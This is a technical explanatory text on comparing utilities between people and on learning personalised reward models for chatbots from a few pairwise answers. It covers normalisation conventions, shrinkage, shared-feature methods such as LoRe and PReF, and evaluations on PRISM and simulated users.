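To average utilities across people, an analyst therefore has to choose a rule for converting one person's units into another's. A shared $\beta$ is one rule, which counts everyone's noise as the same amount of utility. In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed a similar rule, which counts the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice as equal for everyone. One objection is that people who notice finer differences then count for more. A defender can reply that the rule at least uses something observable about each person, and that a difference nobody can notice arguably shouldn't count.

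Other rules use the person's utilities for a list of options. Suppose we used lotteries to measure the following utilities for four replies, with each person's least favourite set at 0 and favourite at 100.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 50 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

Neither person prefers C or D to A, so the choice is between A and B. Suppose also that Ana would pay \$40 to get her favourite instead of her least favourite, that Ben would pay \$10, and that smaller utility differences are worth proportionally less.

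| Convention | Ana's gain from A | Ben's gain from B | Better on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal range | 0.55 | 0.50 | A |
| Equal variance | 1.34 | 1.41 | B |
| Equal gap between the best option and the average | 0.86 | 1.00 | B |
| Money | \$22 | \$5 | A |

The **equal range** convention, which *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* calls max-min normalisation, gives everyone the same difference in utility between their best and worst options. It relies on the ethical judgement that each person's whole range of outcomes matters equally. With only two options, this amounts to a majority vote, so someone who hardly cares counts as much as someone whose livelihood is at stake. The best reply is that elections work the same way, and that the range can cover many decisions at once. If a developer fixes each annotator's range over all prompts together, an annotator who cares about legal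 questions but not recipes has more influence on the legal ones.

**Equal variance** makes the average squared difference between two randomly chosen options the same for everyone. This corrects a problem with equal range, which looks only at the two extreme options. Under equal range, someone who finds half the options excellent and half terrible has more influence over a typical choice than someone who puts most of them in the middle. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends equal variance as the most plausible way to give everyone an "equal say". One can object that an equal say isn't equal concern for people's welfare, because some people may gain or lose more than others. Defenders can answer that a fair procedure doesn't need to establish how strongly anyone feels.

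Both conventions depend on which options are on the list. If we add an offensive reply that Ana places 100 points below C and Ben places level with C, Ana's range doubles. Her gain from A falls to 0.275 under equal range, and B comes first. People can also benefit from lying. If Ana claims that B is as bad for her as C and D, her gain under equal variance rises to 2.31, and A comes first.

According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, these weaknesses are unavoidable for any normalisation that never selects an option when another is better for someone and worse for nobody, and that doesn't simply follow one person's wishes. Such a normalisation can't be independent of irrelevant alternatives or immune to lying. An analyst can limit the effect of irrelevant alternatives by fixing a broad list of options in advance.

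**Money or time.** A money unit, unlike the other units, can be found from ordinary choices that involve a price. Dividing a person's weight on travel time by their weight on cost cancels $\beta$, because $\beta$ multiplies both. The estimate still depends on the model. In Hess and Rose's data, an hour's travel time was worth about 38 kroner in the simplest model and 9 kroner in a model where people differed only in scale.

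Using money as the common unit implies that a dollar matters equally to everyone. Rich people then have more influence, because they give up less of what they want when they pay. Economists who defend this approach reply that if A is worth \$22 to Ana and B is worth \$5 to Ben, Ana could pay Ben \$10 and both would be better off with A. But if Ana doesn't pay, Ben is worse off with A. Weighting each dollar by income would reduce the advantage of the rich, but someone has to choose the weights. Time is more equally distributed than money, but an hour is harder to spare for someone with two jobs.

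### Harsanyi's impartial observer

The economist John Harsanyi proposed in the 1950s that we imagine an observer who has an equal chance of becoming each person, with that person's tastes and circumstances. Choosing either reply, A or B, gives the observer an even chance of receiving it as Ana or as Ben. If the observer's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and respect Ana's and Ben's own preferences, the observer chooses the reply with the higher average utility on a single scale. The ethical judgement is that we should treat benefits to different people as a self-interested person would treat their own possible outcomes.

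To use the thought experiment, the observer must already be able to compare being Ana with being Ben, which is the comparison the analyst was looking for. Two observers might also disagree. Harsanyi replied that people make such comparisons all the time, for example when deciding which of two friends would enjoy a gift more. He also argued that people's tastes have causes, such as their biology and upbringing, and that observers who fully understood these causes would agree. Critics answer that one can know why Ben prefers B without knowing how to weigh his gain against Ana's.

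### Whether the comparison is factual

In the 1930s, the economist Lionel Robbins doubted that any evidence could settle comparisons of utility between people. He described a high-caste Indian who said he was capable of ten times as much happiness as a man of low caste. Robbins had no sympathy with this view, but he saw no way to refute it by observation, as one could refute a claim about prices. He concluded that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction is an ethical assumption, not a scientific finding.

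The best reply is that we have evidence besides choices. We use people's behaviour, their bodies and what we know of similar injuries to judge that someone with a broken leg suffers more than someone with a scratched finger. If this isn't knowledge, it is hard to see how we could know anything about other people's feelings.

Robbins's defenders can respond that each of these inferences assumes that similar bodies and behaviour go with similar feelings. They can add that this assumption is least certain when the differences are small, as they usually are between two chatbot replies. Robbins's view doesn't rule out averaging utilities. He was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, as long as economists didn't present this as a scientific result.

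Amartya Sen suggested partial comparability, a position between full comparability and none. It requires only a range for the rate that converts one person's units into another's, not the exact rate. In the example at the start of this section, A is better as long as the factor multiplying Ben's utilities is below 2. An analyst who is confident that the factor lies between 0.5 and 1.5 can therefore choose A, but if it could be as high as 4, the comparison is undecided.

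## Estimating one person's utilities from a few answers

If a chatbot can give Ana and Ben different replies, its developer no longer has to decide how to weigh her utility against his, because each can get the reply that is best on their own scale. But the developer then needs to know what Ana wants, and she may be willing to answer only five or ten questions.

One answer to a pairwise comparison carries at most one bit of information. Five answers can form 32 patterns, so they distinguish at most 32 kinds of person. Putting ten options in order takes at least 22 answers, even from someone who never makes a mistake. Noise reduces the information in each answer. If Ana chooses her preferred option 73% of the time, and each option is equally likely beforehand to be the one she prefers, one answer gives only 0.16 bits of information about which it is. Any usable estimate from a few answers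 therefore has to draw on other people's answers as well.

### Two types and three answers

Suppose there are two equally common types of user. The first chooses a concise reply over a detailed one with probability 0.8, the second with probability 0.3. A new user chooses the concise reply three times. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this user belongs to the first type is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8^3}{0.5 \times 0.8^3 + 0.5 \times 0.3^3} = \frac{0.512}{0.512 + 0.027} = 0.95.$$

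It rose from 0.50 before any answers to 0.73 after the first and 0.88 after the second. The predicted probability that the user will choose the concise reply next time is now 0.77.

The user's own answers supply only the ratio of 0.512 to 0.027, about 19 to 1. The two probabilities and the types' equal shares come from other people. If the first type made up only 10% of users, the same three answers would give that type a probability of 0.68.

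Even so, three answers help a lot. A developer who gives everyone the concise reply matches each user's choice 55% of the time. Asking each user three questions beforehand raises this to 68%, and knowing everyone's type would raise it to 75%.

### Shrinking towards the population

Most populations don't divide neatly into two types. A hierarchical model assumes instead that each person's utility difference comes from a continuous distribution, which the analyst estimates from everybody's answers. If that distribution is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, the estimate for one person is approximately

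$$\hat v = a\,v_{\text{own}} + (1-a)\,\mu, \qquad a = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2},$$

where $v_{\text{own}}$ is the log odds from the person's own answers (with $\beta = 1$) and $s$ is its standard error. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls each estimate towards the population mean. Suppose the average person prefers the concise reply by 0.5, and a new user chooses it 80% of the time, which gives log odds of 1.39.

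| Concise choices | Spread between people, $\tau$ | Weight on own answers, $a$ | Estimated lead of the concise reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 out of 5 | 1 | 44% | 0.89 |
| 40 out of 50 | 1 | 89% | 1.29 |
| 4 out of 5 | 0.3 | 7% | 0.56 |

The spread $\tau$ matters as much as the number of answers. Anonymous data don't generally identify $\tau$, so the analyst needs linked answers from at least some people. Shrinkage reduces the average error across the population, but it makes people with unusual tastes look more ordinary than they are until they have answered many questions.

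Fitting a separate parameter for each person without shrinkage can distort even the estimates of parameters that everyone shares. Suppose each person $i$ has their own taste for detail, $\alpha_i$, and everyone values a warm tone at 1. Each person compares a detailed reply with a short one twice, and the second time the detailed reply is also warmer. The log odds of choosing the detailed reply are $\alpha_i$ the first time and $\alpha_i + 1$ the second.

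People who give the same answer twice get an infinite $\alpha_i$ and contribute nothing to $b$, the estimate for warmth. For people who switch, the best-fitting $\alpha_i$ is $-b/2$, which gives each answer from someone who switches towards the warmer reply a probability of $\sigma(b/2)$. Among the switchers, $\sigma(1)$, or 73%, switch in that direction. Fitting the model therefore sets $\sigma(b/2) = \sigma(1)$, which gives $b = 2$, double the true value, however many people answer. Econometricians call this the incidental parameters problem. The bias shrinks as each person answers more questions, and a hierarchical model avoids it if the assumed distribution of tastes is right.

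Some recent reward models include shrinkage. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) write each person's weights as a population part plus a personal deviation, and penalise the squared size of the deviation. This penalty works like a normal prior centred on zero, so someone with few answers stays close to the population. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) uses a similar method for researchers who compare research proposals. The method starts each researcher's deviation at zero and refits it as answers come in, while keeping the population's score fixed.

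### Features learned from everyone

A person's weights have to apply to something. In the standard design, they apply to a short list of features $\phi(x, y)$ of the prompt and reply, which the developer learns from everyone's answers. Person $i$'s reward is $r_i(x,y) = w_i \cdot \phi(x,y)$, and the log-likelihood is

$$\sum_i \sum_j \log \sigma\Big(w_i \cdot \big[\phi(x_{ij}, y^{+}_{ij}) - \phi(x_{ij}, y^{-}_{ij})\big]\Big),$$

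where $y^{+}_{ij}$ is the reply that person $i$ chose in their $j$th comparison and $y^{-}_{ij}$ the one they rejected. Fitting usually takes three steps.

1. Run every reply through a pretrained model, which turns it into a long list of numbers, often several thousand.
2. Learn a function that condenses this list into a few features, and at the same time learn the weights of every person in the training data.
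3. For a new person, freeze the features and fit only the weights to that person's answers.

The last step is a logistic regression with a few coefficients, which is easy to solve. The middle step is harder because features and weights multiply each other, so training can converge to different solutions from different starting points.

Three groups proposed this design at about the same time. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) requires each person's weights to be non-negative and sum to one. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called PReF, which applies a standard matrix factorisation to a table of answers with a row for each person and a column for each pair. PReF uses the result as the starting point for maximising the likelihood with a penalty on large weights. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences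 with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single output of an ordinary reward model with several outputs, one for each feature.

Suppose the features are detail and warmth, and LoRe gives a new user nonnegative weights $w$ and $1-w$. In each of four questions, one reply scores 2 higher on detail and 2 lower on warmth, and the user picks that reply three times. The utility difference is $2w - 2(1-w) = 4w - 2$, and setting $\sigma(4w-2) = 0.75$ gives $w = 0.77$. The model can now predict choices between replies that nobody has compared. If one reply scores 1 higher on detail and 2 lower on warmth, the predicted chance that the user picks it is 58%. If the user had picked the more detailed reply all four times, the estimate would have been $w = 1$, because the constraint on the weights keeps it from growing without limit.

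But the constraint also prevents the model from fitting some people's preferences. With a single feature, every user gets the same reward function, so the model can't fit two people with opposite tastes. Eldagla and colleagues tested this on simulated users who often disagreed about the same pairs. With one feature, LoRe predicted 51% of choices correctly, while their model, which allows negative weights, predicted 89%. LoRe also reached 89% with two features, because one can be the opposite of the other.

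The second step has to use information about who gave each answer. Barreto and colleagues also tried taking the features from a reward model trained on pooled answers and fitting weights to each new person. This did no better than giving everyone the same reward. Training on pooled answers is unlikely to produce a feature for a quality that half the people like and half dislike, because such a feature doesn't help predict the average choice.

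### Ideal points and encoders

Some earlier models represent people differently. PAL, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives each person an ideal point in a learned space, and replies closer to that point score higher. The point is a blend of a few prototypes that everyone shares. Suppose the only dimension is length, and three replies have lengths of 1, 2 and 4 hundred words. Someone whose ideal is 2 values them at −1, 0 and −4 if the reward is minus the squared distance. With length as the only feature and a weight on it, nobody could like the middle reply best. The ideal-point reward can, because it expands to

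$$-(y - z_i)^2 = 2z_i\,y - y^2 - z_i^2.$$

The last term is the same for every reply, so it cancels in comparisons. The other terms form a weighted sum of two features, length and length squared, and the weight on length squared is the same for everyone. This version of the ideal-point model is therefore a special case of the shared-feature model.

Variational preference learning (VPL), from Poddar and colleagues (2024), trains a second network, an encoder, to turn all of a person's answers into a list of numbers called the latent code. The reward model then scores each reply given that code. A new person needs no fitting, because the encoder produces a code as soon as it has some answers. VPL adds noise to the codes during training so that the reward model also learns to handle codes between those of the people in the training data. Bose and colleagues found that the codes changed little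 as new people gave more answers, so the predictions hardly improved. Logistic regression on frozen features doesn't have this problem, since each new answer enters the likelihood directly.

Park and colleagues (2024) put a small neural network between the frozen language model and each person's weights. When Barreto and colleagues tried this with ten answers from each new person, it did poorly, probably because it had too many parameters to learn from so few answers.

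### What is identified

With enough answers from enough people, the data identify each person's utility differences, in units of their own noise, and the space of reward functions that the features can produce. They don't identify the features themselves. Suppose Ana's reward is $2d + m$, where $d$ is detail and $m$ is warmth, and Ben's is just $m$. Define two new features, $s = d + m$ and $t = d - m$. Ana's reward is now $1.5s + 0.5t$ and Ben's is $0.5s - 0.5t$. The predictions for both people are unchanged, but Ana's weights no longer show directly that she cares twice as much about detail as about warmth.

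The same is true of any invertible transformation of the features, provided the weights undergo the inverse transformation, as Shenfeld and colleagues and Eldagla and colleagues point out. Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name each learned feature from the replies that scored highest and lowest on it. Its labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", were close to the traits the researchers had built into their simulated users. Such labels can be useful, but they describe one choice of axes among many that predict equally well.

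LoRe's constraint on the weights narrows the choice of features but doesn't always determine it. Suppose there are two features and everyone's weight on the first is between 0.2 and 0.8. We could replace the features with two blends, one made of 80% the first feature and 20% the second, and the other the reverse. Someone with a weight of 0.8 on the first feature then has a weight of 1 on the first blend. The predictions are the same, but a person who seemed to have mixed tastes now seems to care about only one thing. The data can determine the features only if some people care about just one of them.

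The split between population and person also needs a convention. Adding a vector to the population's weights and subtracting it from everyone's deviation leaves all the rewards the same, so the penalty determines which part of a taste counts as shared.

Personal rewards, like ordinary ones, are comparable only within a prompt, because each prompt's rewards include an arbitrary constant. This is a problem for *PerSPL* (2026), which supplements a user's few answers by having the model label replies the user never judged. The method must account for that constant before it can label single replies.

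### How many people, answers and shared questions

Suppose 1,000 people could each judge 500 pairs, and five features describe everyone's tastes. The full table has 500,000 log odds, but a table generated by five features has only $5 \times (1{,}000 + 500 - 5) = 7{,}475$ free parameters, or about 7.5 per person. Each answer is a single noisy choice, so a reliable fit needs considerably more than 7.5 answers per person. If the features are a function of the text, instead of free parameters for each pair, adding pairs no longer adds parameters, but each person still has five weights.

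Real data sets often contain fewer answers per person than this. The version of PRISM that Bose and colleagues used averaged about four training examples per person. Adding people can make the features more accurate, but the uncertainty about one person's weights remains.

More features increase that uncertainty. Suppose two replies differ by 1 in either direction on every feature, the features vary independently, and the choices are close to even. After ten answers, the standard error of a predicted utility difference, without shrinkage, is about 0.63 with one feature and 1.4 with five. But too few features can't describe how people differ. With 40 answers per person on a version of PRISM with simulated annotators, Shenfeld and colleagues saw little gain beyond six features.

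Barreto and colleagues study how to divide a fixed budget of answers between people. Let $m$ be the number of people and $n$ the number of answers from each. For any given model, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the average loss in the training data differs from the true average loss by at most

$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

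Here the loss lies between 0 and 1, $V_{\text{within}}$ is how much it varies between one person's answers, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much its average varies between people. More answers per person reduce only the effect of $V_{\text{within}}$. Suppose $V_{\text{within}} = 0.04$, $V_{\text{between}} = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and the budget is 10,000 answers. The bound is then 0.043 with 100 people, 0.011 with 1,000 and 0.006 with 10,000.

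The bound is therefore lowest when each person gives a single answer. But a personal model needs more than one answer per person, because with one answer each, the data are effectively anonymous and don't show how one of a person's tastes relates to another. The bound also assumes that the model is already given, so it leaves out the difficulty of learning each person's weights. It is still a good reason to recruit many people who each answer a moderate number of questions instead of a few who answer thousands.

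The people in the training data must also differ in the relative weights they give to features. If each person weights detail and warmth equally, the fit can learn only the sum of the two, which can't represent a new user who likes detail but dislikes warmth. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, argues that the users' weights must span every direction of reward that can change which reply is best. If they do, the total reward lost by a method that simply acts on its current best estimate stays bounded, however long it runs. Otherwise, the losses of every method in a broad class keep growing, at least logarithmically.

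Overlapping questions make it easier to tell differences between people from differences between prompts. If Ana judges only recipes and prefers the detailed ones, while Ben judges only legal advice and prefers it short, they may have different tastes, or everyone may like detailed recipes and short legal advice. Having both of them judge the same pairs would show which is true. Without overlap, the developer has to assume that a feature such as detail means the same thing in both settings. Shenfeld and colleagues describe their learning problem as ill-posed without overlap. PRISM's participants rarely judged the same replies, so the researchers added judgements by language models simulating users, about 50 for each prompt.

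Training data may not always need to record who gave each answer, provided each new user's answers are linked. In simulated control tasks, *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) trained one version of its method without this information. After each new user had answered 30 questions, that version adapted better than VPL, which had the information. This is consistent with the earlier results on anonymous data, because the new user's 30 answers are linked to each other.

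A developer can also report how uncertain the weights are. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, compute a posterior distribution over a person's weights on a set of known reward functions, and use its mean to blend language models that each specialise in one of them. In simulations, their 90% intervals contained the true weights (multiplied by the noise parameter) 88.9% of the time after ten comparisons and 89.2% after 25. The simulations drew people from the model's own prior, so they don't show how often the intervals would contain the true weights if the prior were wrong. Intervals with accurate coverage can also be too wide to be much use.

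### Choosing the questions

With so few answers, the choice of questions matters. In the two-type example, suppose the developer can ask one of three questions and measures each by the information it is expected to give about the user's type.

| Probability of choosing the first reply, type 1 | Type 2 | Expected information, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.191 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.014 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.007 |

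The last question has the least predictable answer, but it gives the least information because both types are nearly undecided about it. Questions are more useful when the types would answer them differently.

*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) applies this rule to software interface designs. Its method treats each earlier user as a type and selects the questions expected to reveal most about which earlier users the new user resembles. It uses the answers to weight the earlier users, then predicts the new user's choices from their weighted choices.

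PReF has no types, so it looks for directions in which a person's weights are still uncertain. It keeps a matrix

$$H = \sum_s \sigma'_s\, \Delta_s \Delta_s^{\top} + \rho I,$$

where $\Delta_s$ is the difference in features in question $s$, $\sigma'_s$ is the slope of the logistic curve at the predicted utility difference, and $\rho$ is the strength of the penalty. The next question is the one with the largest $\Delta^{\top} H^{-1} \Delta$. Suppose a user has answered four questions in which the replies differed by 2 in detail and not at all in warmth, each with a slope of 0.25, and $\rho = 1$. Then $H$ has 5 on the diagonal for detail and 1 for warmth. Another such question about detail scores $4/5 = 0.8$, and a similar one about warmth scores $4/1 = 4$, so PReF asks about warmth. It can also generate two replies that differ in the direction it wants to test. With questions chosen this way,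 15 answers did as well as more than 40 answers to random questions.

When tastes are correlated, an answer about one also helps us estimate another. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) learn these correlations from people with complete preference profiles, then use them to choose a new person's questions and estimate the preferences they didn't ask about. Suppose users' preferences for worked examples and for definitions are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6. If a user wants examples one standard deviation more than average, our best guess is that they want definitions 0.6 standard deviations more than average. Our uncertainty about definitions falls only from 1 standard deviation to 0.8, so a direct question is still worthwhile if definitions matter. Bose, Li and colleagues report that their method matched users' true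 preferences better than a questioner trained by reinforcement learning, with 2.5 to 15 times fewer interactions.

### Side information

Before the first answer, a developer may know a user's age, country or occupation, or have the user's one-sentence description of what they want. A hierarchical model can use this information by letting the population mean $\mu$ depend on it, while the user's own answers still change the estimate.

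Suppose 60% of engineers but only 40% of other users belong to the type that usually prefers concise replies. A randomly selected engineer then chooses the concise reply with probability $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.60$. This is an average over engineers, each of whom has a probability of either 0.8 or 0.3. A developer who assumes that every engineer usually prefers concise replies is wrong about 40% of them.

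The user's own choices soon outweigh the job title. Being an engineer multiplies the odds of the first type by 1.5, while choosing the concise reply once multiplies them by 2.7. An engineer who picks the detailed reply twice has only an 11% chance of belonging to the first type. Bose and colleagues similarly object that models that sort people by demographics or personality can miss the differences within each group.

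Self-descriptions are more specific, but people may find it hard to put their tastes into words. Each PRISM participant wrote instructions for how they wanted a chatbot to behave. In a test by Shenfeld and colleagues, replies that followed these instructions beat ordinary replies 62% of the time, compared with 77% for replies based on five pairwise answers. A language model judged the replies and had also simulated many of the answers, so the results may overstate how well the method that learned from those answers performs.

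A language model can also turn a description of someone into a starting guess about their utilities. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) prompts a language model to state a user's trade-offs, such as how much they would pay for a feature, and converts the reply into a prior for the user's weights. Across seven data sets, this prior helped as much as surveying about 6 to 40 other users. Most of the benefit came from the language model's knowledge of the task rather than of the individual.

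The language model also gave its guesses far too little uncertainty. As the table on shrinkage shows, if people's tastes have a standard deviation of 1 but the prior puts it at 0.3, five answers get a weight of 7% instead of 44%, so the user's answers hardly correct the guess. *Agentic-Priors* therefore sets the spread separately, without using the language model.

### Tastes outside the learned space

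A limited list of features also limits the tastes the model can represent, as *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) notes for robots that learn what people want. If the model can't represent someone's tastes, it still gives an estimate, which is the combination of listed features that best matches their answers.

Suppose Ana cares only about whether a reply cites sources, which adds 2 to its utility for her, but the learned features are detail and warmth. In each of her questions, one reply cites sources and the other doesn't, and 80% of the time the one with sources is also the more detailed one. She picks the reply with sources 88% of the time, so she picks the more detailed one $0.8 \times 0.88 + 0.2 \times 0.12 = 73\%$ of the time. The fitted model therefore gives detail a positive weight. It predicts that she will pick a detailed reply without sources over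 a short one with them 73% of the time, but she does so only 12% of the time. More questions of the same kind would shrink the standard error of the weight on detail without correcting this prediction.

Models with a few fixed types fail more abruptly. Someone who chooses the concise reply exactly half the time fits neither the 0.8 type nor the 0.3 type, but the second is slightly closer. After 300 answers, the model will almost certainly assign this person to the second type and predict a concise choice 30% of the time. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* says that when each known type has a separate reward model, the usual remedy is to retrain or fine-tune on new data, which is slow and expensive.

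The developer can notice the problem only by checking the predictions against answers that weren't used in the fit. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* leaves out one of a researcher's comparisons at a time. If the same kind of error recurs after the weights have adapted, the method looks for an extra rule that applies only to that researcher and tests it on the comparisons it left out. Only one question in five makes Ana choose between detail and sources, so 20 answers contain about four that could reveal the mistake. A method that chooses questions by their uncertainty won't seek out more of these, because its model has no feature for sources and its uncertainty estimates therefore don't cover them.

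## How well personalised models predict individual choices

Developers usually test a personal reward model by its held-out accuracy. They set aside some of a person's comparisons, fit the model to the rest, and count how often it gives the higher score to the reply the person chose in the comparisons they set aside. Random guessing gets 50%. The baseline is a single shared reward model, which can already predict many choices without any information about the individual, because most people prefer a clear and correct reply to a poor one.

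### Data sets that record who answered

Most of the evidence on real people comes from PRISM, a dataset of ratings by 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). The researchers recruited participants through the website Prolific and matched the British and American samples to the census. Participants wrote their own prompts, many about values or controversial topics, and rated up to four replies on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Each rating is linked to a pseudonymous identifier. Researchers then turn the ratings into comparisons.

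*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer dataset, Community Alignment. The researchers hired annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling platform and paid them \$28 to \$90 an hour. Annotators chose the best of four replies to prompts they wrote themselves and to prompts that other people also judged.

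Two older collections also record who answered. Chatbot Arena has 33,000 public conversations from 13,383 visitors, but few visitors voted often. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) kept only prompts on which tastes might differ, pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed, and visitors with at least five comparisons, which left 131 visitors. Reddit TLDR, a set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, has few people but thousands of answers from each.

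| Data set | People | Answers per person |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | Median 19 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Median 67 |
| Chatbot Arena, filtered | 131 | Median 7 |
| Reddit TLDR, filtered | 40 | Mean of about 3,750 |

Only Community Alignment has substantial overlap between annotators, with at least ten people judging the same replies for 2,582 of its prompts. In PRISM, each prompt has one annotator.

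### Accuracy for people unseen in training

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on the choices of 1,286 real people in the PRISM dataset. They learned LoRe's features from half of the participants, then fitted weights for each person in the other half using about four of that person's answers. LoRe correctly predicted 71.0% of these people's remaining choices, compared with 61.0% for a shared Bradley–Terry model.

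*One Adapts to Any* (2026) reran LoRe and several other methods and did not find this gain. It filtered PRISM in the same way and repeated the test with 20 random splits of people into seen and unseen. The table shows accuracy for unseen people, with the standard deviation across the 20 splits. Fitting used about half of each unseen person's data in PRISM and 50 answers per unseen person in Reddit TLDR.

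| Method | PRISM | Reddit TLDR |
|---|---|---|
| Shared Bradley–Terry model | 64.2% ± 0.6 | 68.2% ± 0.8 |
| GPO | 64.2% ± 1.0 | 68.6% ± 1.2 |
| VPL | 64.0% ± 1.2 | 67.9% ± 1.0 |
| PAL | 61.4% ± 0.8 | 66.7% ± 0.9 |
| LoRe | 63.1% ± 0.8 | 68.8% ± 1.1 |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 64.5% ± 1.1 | 68.0% ± 1.3 |
| Meta reward modelling | 64.9% ± 0.4 | 69.5% ± 0.8 |

GPO uses a network that takes a person's earlier comparisons as input, and SynthesizeMe uses them to generate a description of the person. Meta reward modelling learns starting weights that need only a small adjustment to suit a new person. It is the paper's own method, so the comparison is independent only for the other methods. A version of meta reward modelling built on a newer pretrained reward model reached 65.2% and 69.8%, but part of that improvement may come from the newer model.

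The two papers probably didn't test on the same pairs. Before any further training, the pretrained reward model that supplied the features scored 57.3% on unseen PRISM participants in LoRe's original test and 59.5% in the rerun. On Reddit TLDR, it scored 57.3% and 62.6%. Until someone explains these differences, LoRe's ten-point gain is weak evidence that four answers per person are enough.

Ryan and colleagues also found that personalisation gave little or no improvement over a shared model. On their filtered PRISM data, a shared model with 8 billion parameters reached 64.3% accuracy (95% interval about ±1.7 points). VPL reached 58.2%, GPO 56.5% and PAL 54.2%, but the shared model had the advantage that it could train on the unfiltered data. Adding SynthesizeMe's descriptions to the shared model lowered its accuracy to 63.1%. With 70 billion parameters, the descriptions raised accuracy from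 63.5% to 64.0% on PRISM and from 71.5% to 72.2% on Chatbot Arena. The Chatbot Arena intervals extend more than five points either way, so that test could easily miss a useful gain.

In the rerun, every personal method improved as new people supplied more answers, although LoRe improved noticeably only with larger numbers of answers. On Chatbot Arena, Ryan and colleagues had a language model judge replies using 2 to 15 of a person's earlier answers. Each extra answer raised its accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. However, the model started at 57%, far below the trained shared model's 71%, so some of what it learned from a person's answers may have been tastes that most people share.

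Average accuracy can hide people whose choices the model predicts badly. In the rerun, accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of PRISM participants was only 38%, even with meta reward modelling. Chance alone can produce a figure this low, so it does not show that the model had their preferences backwards. If the model were right 65% of the time for everybody and each person had ten test pairs, the worst tenth would still average 37%.

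### Returning participants

Held-out accuracy doesn't measure whether people like the replies of a language model trained for them. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly by bringing back 530 PRISM participants two years after the original study and having each talk to four models without knowing which was which. The four were the original model, a version given a written description of the participant, a model trained on everyone's PRISM answers, and another trained on those answers that also used a code learned for each participant.

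| Model | Chosen as the best first reply |
|---|---|
| Trained with a personal code | 31.8% |
| Trained on pooled answers | 28.5% |
| Original model | 22.0% |
| Given a written description | 17.7% |

The difference between the personal and pooled models is equivalent to a 53% win rate in direct comparisons, which was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests. After longer conversations, the two didn't differ significantly in how often people ranked them first. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the pooled model 4.3 points above the original and the personal model 5.8 points above it, so about three quarters of the personal model's improvement came from training on everyone's answers.

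Both trained models wrote longer replies than the others, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of choosing a first reply by 1.57. Reply length explains much of the pooled model's lead over the original, but not the personal model's small lead over the pooled one, because those two models' replies were about equally long.

The pooled model may also have learned some personal tastes indirectly. Kirk and colleagues note that people with different preferences ask different questions, so a pooled model can partly adapt to the person by adapting to the prompt. A personalised model's small gain over a pooled one therefore doesn't imply that people's preferences differ only slightly.

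### Larger gains on simulated users

PersonalLLM, a popular test set, has 10,402 prompts with eight replies each and scores from ten existing reward models. Each simulated user has random weights on these scores. In the version that Bose and colleagues used, the user always prefers the reply with the highest weighted score to the one with the lowest. Given nine answers from each new user, LoRe reached 93.3% accuracy on the most diverse population, compared with 86.4% for a shared model. On the least diverse population, the figures were 96.1% and 93.1%.

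These users suit LoRe unusually well because their weights are non-negative and sum to one, as LoRe assumes, and they never make mistakes. The test shows that LoRe can learn such tastes from nine answers, but not whether real people have them. On data from real people, the rerun found a loss of 1.1 points on PRISM and a gain of 0.6 points on Reddit TLDR.

Other simulations build in similar structure. Shenfeld and colleagues gave each of 84 simulated users two traits, such as a preference for long replies. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluates its method on PersonalLLM and on two other datasets, UF-P-2 and UF-P-4, in which researchers constructed users who value different qualities of a reply. None of these three datasets contains the choices of real individuals.

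Language models that simulate particular people don't assume a formula for utility, but they predict individuals' choices poorly. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's demographic details, values and stated wishes for a chatbot, then asked it to rank the four conversations the participant had ranked. It ranked the participant's favourite first 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When the simulated user held its own conversations with the four models, its favourite matched the participant's only 32.3% of the time.

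The simulated rankings were much more accurate on average. The four models' overall strengths correlated at 0.99 with those estimated from real people. But when GPT-4o judged the real conversations, it ranked the pooled model above the personal one, reversing the most important comparison here.

Other people's judgements are also an imperfect substitute for the user's own. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained reward models to predict human ratings of personalised replies, but the models' scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings. Even trained annotators agreed with each other only moderately.

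### The ceiling set by inconsistent answers

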